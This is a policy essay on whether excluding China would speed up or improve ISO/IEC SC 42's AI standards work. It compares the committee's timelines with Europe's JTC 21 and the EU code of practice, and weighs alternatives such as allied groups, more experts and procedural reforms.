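SC 42 would probably not work much faster without China, and its safety documents might be weaker. The committee takes nearly three years to write a standard, and a European AI committee where China has no vote has been even slower. China also leads two of the SC 42 documents closest to frontier safety, TS 8200 and TS 25568.

The voting thresholds wouldn't change either. If China left and all 54 remaining P-members voted, it would still take 19 votes to stop a new proposal and 14 to stop an enquiry draft. Since the other members can't exclude China, countries that want to work without it would have to do so elsewhere.

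### How long SC 42 takes

The table covers eight projects. For unfinished ones, the months run to June 2026, when ISO listed the stage each had reached.

| Project | Began | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42001, AI management systems | August 2020 | Published December 2023 | 40 |
| TS 8200, controllability | August 2021 | Published April 2024 | 32 |
| 42005, impact assessment | August 2022 | Published May 2025 | 34 |
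| 42006, certifying bodies | January 2023 | Published July 2025 | About 30 |
| TR 42103, synthetic data | April 2023 | Committee draft | 38 so far |
| 42105, human oversight | August 2023 | Final draft | 34 so far |
| 42102, AI methods and capabilities | August 2023 | Enquiry vote | 34 so far |
| 22989-2, healthcare terminology | August 2024 | No committee draft yet | 22 so far |

Three of the starting dates come from *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, *ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024* and *ISO/IEC 42006* on AI Standards Hub, a British tracking site. DIN gives the start dates for 42005 and 42102, and Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 22989-2* gives the healthcare project's registration date. SC 42 approved the synthetic data report at its April 2023 plenary. The dates don't all mark the same event. TS 8200 only went to its first ballot in 2021, and SC 42 didn't approve the project plan for 42001 until October 2020. Counted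 from that approval, 42001 took 38 months.

The four published documents took 34 months on average. Several others missed their targets. The explainability specification from ISO/IEC (2025) came out ten months late, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) came out four months late. ISO/IEC 42001 was also four months late, judging by the August 2023 date in *Managing AI*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. But ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) appeared about ten weeks early.

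The default ballots and the committee consultation take 38 weeks, or about a quarter of the average development time. Most of the rest is drafting and answering comments. Both 42001 and TS 8200 took more than 26 months to reach the draft that went to a formal vote. After that, 42001 took another 13 months and TS 8200 only five. By contrast, 42006 took nine months to reach its first listed draft and more than 20 months after that.

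If China were the main cause of delay, we might expect the projects it opposes to move slowly and its own to move quickly. There is some evidence that its own do. The Chinese-led specification on efficient model training went to its first ballot in mid-2024, and ISO listed it as published by June 2026, so the process took at most about two years. But a specification has to pass fewer ballots than a full standard, and any country has a reason to hurry its own project.

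There is less support for the first half. At the October 2024 plenary, SC 42 agreed to ballot proposals on the reliability of AI systems, the output quality of generative AI, the description of machine-learning models and the removal of personal details from training data. Twenty months later, none of the four had reached the committee draft stage. China didn't object to any of the ballots. Only the United States objected to the one on personal details, according to the resolutions from the Bureau of Indian Standards. Working-group discussions are private, so Chinese experts could have slowed the drafts there, but one of the four had a Chinese editor.

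SC 42's leaders explain the difficulties differently. Their 2025 business plan mentions the strain of running a growing number of projects and fatigue from overlapping calls. In response, they trained editors, set up a group on how to write better proposals and surveyed the national bodies about their problems. A committee is unlikely to accuse one of its own members in a document it sends to its parent committee, so the lack of any complaint about China means little. The remedies are more informative, because they would help with overloaded volunteers and poorly prepared proposals but would do nothing about a hostile state.

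### How fast AI changes in the meantime

METR, an independent AI evaluator, tracks the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, on mostly software tasks, this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that rate it would double more than nine times during a 34-month project. Even if drafting took no time, the 38 weeks of default ballots and comments would allow a fivefold increase. If China's departure somehow saved six months, there would still be almost eight doublings from the project's start to publication.

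Rules on reporting incidents or copying model weights stay useful as models improve, but a fixed set of test tasks doesn't, since models may soon pass all of them. As of June 2026, ISO listed a red teaming specification, TS 42119-7, and the generative AI testing project, 42119-8, at the first stage after approval. If they take as long as the average project, the experts will have to describe methods that testers can apply to models nobody has built yet.

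### A European committee without a Chinese vote

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, develop the AI Act's standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, where only European national bodies vote. EU law has gone further since 2022. When the European Commission requests a standard, only the national bodies of EU and EEA countries can make the main decisions on it.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The first of the new drafts, on quality management, only went out for public enquiry in October 2025. That month, the two organisations' technical boards adopted emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry vote could be published without the usual second vote.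 The new target was the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late and three and a half years after the Commission's request.

The EU had to delay parts of the AI Act because the standards were not ready. The European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act in June 2026, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they postpone the main deadline for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. A second group of systems has until August 2028. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time.

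China can't have caused these delays by voting. A better explanation is that the Commission requested the standards more than a year before the AI Act became law, so experts had to draft them while the Act's text was still changing. They also couldn't simply copy SC 42's documents. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation manages AI to meet its own objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The United States Studies Centre gives 42001 as an example of how hard it is to fit an international standard into the new European regime. Europe did eventually adopt it, but the Slovenian version listed by iTeh only came out in May 2026, 29 months after the original.

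JTC 21 isn't unusually slow for Europe. The Commission wants to cut the average time for European standards from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission's October 2026 proposal includes clearer deadlines and wider use of specifications from outside bodies, and would clarify when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications", technical rules for use when a standard isn't ready.

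When a few experts finish a draft under the emergency measures, the others lose some of their influence over it, and countries that dislike the result have one fewer round of voting in which to stop it. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission for more openness about who does what in the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

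This shows that a committee can be slow without a Chinese vote, but not that China has no effect on SC 42, because the two committees have different jobs. JTC 21's texts must satisfy a regulator and support legal duties, while SC 42 can publish guidance that does neither. The committees also aren't fully separate. According to DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21's scope includes considering SC 42's standards for adoption, so some SC 42 texts reach Europe after Chinese experts have worked on them. Chinese companies with European offices can also seek seats on national mirror committees. A fair test would need two similar committees writing the same standard, one with China and one without, and no such pair exists.

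### The EU's code of practice

The EU produced a frontier safety text quickly, but not through a standards committee. The AI Act required a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with their duties. Work began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. The process took 40 weeks, about as long as SC 42's default ballots and comment periods alone.

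The code also requires more than any SC 42 document does. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must define levels of risk in advance, say which are unacceptable, and hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Judging by its title, SC 42's incident project covers only the data that a report should contain.

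China had no formal role in approving the code, but neither did any national standards body. Independent experts chaired the drafting groups, read the comments and decided what to write, and participants had no vote. Developers who disliked the text couldn't win by dragging out the discussion, because the Commission could have imposed its own rules if the code had failed. These differences explain how quickly the code was written better than China's absence does.

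The code would be hard to copy internationally because no world regulator exists to take over if the talks fail. It's also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. The code leaves each developer to choose its own risk levels, so even a fast process backed by a regulator didn't settle how much risk is too much.

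### What happened when Washington restricted Huawei

The United States has already limited contact with Huawei, a Chinese company that sits on standards committees. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to give them technology covered by US export rules.

The listing affected committee meetings, though it didn't mention them. The export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can read. But if an engineer in a working group explained an unpublished design with a Huawei employee present, that could count as an export. Companies' lawyers disagreed about what the rules allowed. Some told their engineers to say less, or to stay away from meetings that Huawei attended. IEEE briefly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, and dropped the ban in early June after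 the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

A temporary licence allowed some work on 5G standards to continue that summer, but in August the department replaced it with an advisory opinion, which left many companies unsure. Huawei's engineers kept attending meetings. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that represents many of the largest American technology companies, complained that the confusion had sidelined American companies in some technical discussions. No reliable count exists of the meetings they missed, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the government took it seriously enough to change the rules.

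In June 2020, 13 months after the listing, the department let American companies share less-sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence if the purpose was to develop a standard. The exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates. iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that works on the texts of China's mirror committee for SC 42, had been on the Entity List since October 2019, so Americans who met its staff in a working group were still unsure what they could share without a licence. In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to everyone on the list and to some software and encryption technology. It revised the rules again in July 2024.

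Work on frontier safety could bring the problem back. To explain why one biological test works better than another, an American evaluator might have to describe results that the developer or the government considers sensitive. The United States Studies Centre recommends that governments tell technical experts more clearly what they may discuss about technologies with military uses. Without such instructions, cautious lawyers will tell experts to say nothing, and the committee will get little help from the people who know the tests best.

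### The case for smaller allied groups

Some people would rather write frontier safety standards among allies. A small group could share test results that its members wouldn't show to a rival, and it wouldn't have to bargain with governments that reject its aims. It could build on the network of government AI safety institutes that nine countries and the EU formed in November 2024. China isn't a member. The network has run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same results from the same model, which is the kind of work a dangerous-capability standard would need.

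Most allied groups have been less ambitious. In 2023 the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) agreed that standards for emerging technology should reflect "our shared democratic values", but it also endorsed the open, industry-led approach. The United States and the EU promised to cooperate on strategic standards through their Trade and Technology Council. The United States Studies Centre reports that some observers saw the resulting mechanism as little more than an agreement to exchange emails "when it is considered useful".

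Allies also disagree with each other, as they did over the NSA's ciphers. On AI, the EU has chosen binding rules, while the US government has campaigned against burdensome ones. A group without China would still have to resolve that difference.

The bigger objection to excluding China is that a safety standard protects people only from models whose developers follow it. If Chinese developers had no part in writing the standard, they would have less reason to adopt it, and China could offer other countries its own version. Exovera describes two possible futures for emerging technologies, either a split of this kind between rival sets of standards or Chinese dominance in some of the technologies. A standard written by a closed group would also carry less weight under trade rules.

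Allies could avoid part of this problem by developing and trying out a test among themselves, then offering the method to SC 42, which can now adopt suitable outside documents. The standard could describe how to run and score the test while the dangerous tasks stay unpublished. China would still get a vote on the method, but the slow technical work would be over by then. JTC 21's experience suggests that the group should be small and already agree on what it wants, because excluding China alone doesn't achieve either.

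### The case for sending more experts

Others want democracies to compete inside SC 42. Since drafting takes most of a project's time, a country that supplies good editors and finished text can influence its speed and content. The United States Studies Centre suggests making standards work eligible for research tax credits. Neither the American nor the Australian government had clearly done this by late 2024. The Centre also proposes secondments between national standards bodies and more support for experts from universities and civil society.

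In 2025 the US standards institute NIST began collecting ideas for "zero drafts", early texts that it writes with public input and then offers to standards committees. These drafts could save months at the start of a project, when a new working group often has only an outline.

Adding experts doesn't necessarily make a committee faster, because each one can send comments and the group has to answer them all. If Western governments paid companies for each expert they registered, they would probably end up with many inactive experts, as China has.

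Who pays the experts also matters. An engineer from an AI developer may know a lot about testing, but their employer would bear the cost of a strict standard. Governments that want stronger texts would do better to fund a dozen evaluators from public institutes and universities for the full three years than to send a hundred people to one plenary. Those evaluators could also count towards the five nominations that a new project needs.

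### The case for changing the procedures

A third group would keep the committee's members but change how it works. The United States Studies Centre wants ISO and IEC to publish more data on votes, proposals and contributions. Researchers could then check whether some countries' comments regularly delay drafts or weaken requirements. Exovera reached a similar view in 2022, after finding that a lack of transparency made it hard to tell whether China was shaping standards at other countries' expense.

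Openness could backfire, because delegates who know that their government will read every comment may find it harder to compromise. One answer is to publish the comments and each country's votes only after a project ends. That would be too late to help the losing side, but it would still expose a pattern of obstruction over several projects.

SC 42 could also save time by copying Europe's emergency measure and letting every draft that passes the enquiry vote go straight to publication, even after technical changes. But a country that had accepted one version might then be bound to another. The change would skip only the final vote, which takes six weeks, so it would save far less time than shortening the drafting could.

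For frontier safety, it may be more useful to put only the slow-changing requirements in an International Standard. The standard could require developers to run a recognised test, report the result and follow a stated rule if the model fails. A shorter document, or an outside body such as MLCommons, could maintain the test's tasks and update them every few months so that current models can't already pass them. But whoever controls the tasks would have much of the power, and the countries that voted for the standard might not trust that body.

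### What the governments and companies want

Officially, both Washington and Beijing want to stay in the international committees. The US national standards strategy of 2023 aims for standards that are "technologically sound, earn people's trust, reflect our values". It proposes more participation by American companies and officials, and describes good-faith work on technical merits as essential to standards bodies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more combative, but it is still a plan for fighting inside the committees. It directs the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in standards bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

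China presents itself as the defender of open standards bodies. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. Its action plan of July 2025 supports work on AI standards in ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. China gives up little by taking this position, since it benefits from access to foreign markets and would lose most if allied countries formed a club without it. It also tries to shape the same bodies through state targets and subsidies, so its support for openness doesn't mean that it will leave technical decisions to the experts.

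American technology companies mostly defend open committees as well. They want to sell one product everywhere without paying for separate tests in each market. They would rather see a Chinese proposal early, while they can still change it, than face it later as a foreign regulation. Analysts at Carnegie, Brookings and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose work the United States Studies Centre cites, warn that a government-led overhaul could damage standards bodies that still function.

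These are good arguments for keeping AI products compatible but weaker ones for frontier safety. Companies may sincerely defend SC 42 and still be content if it never sets a limit on dangerous capabilities.
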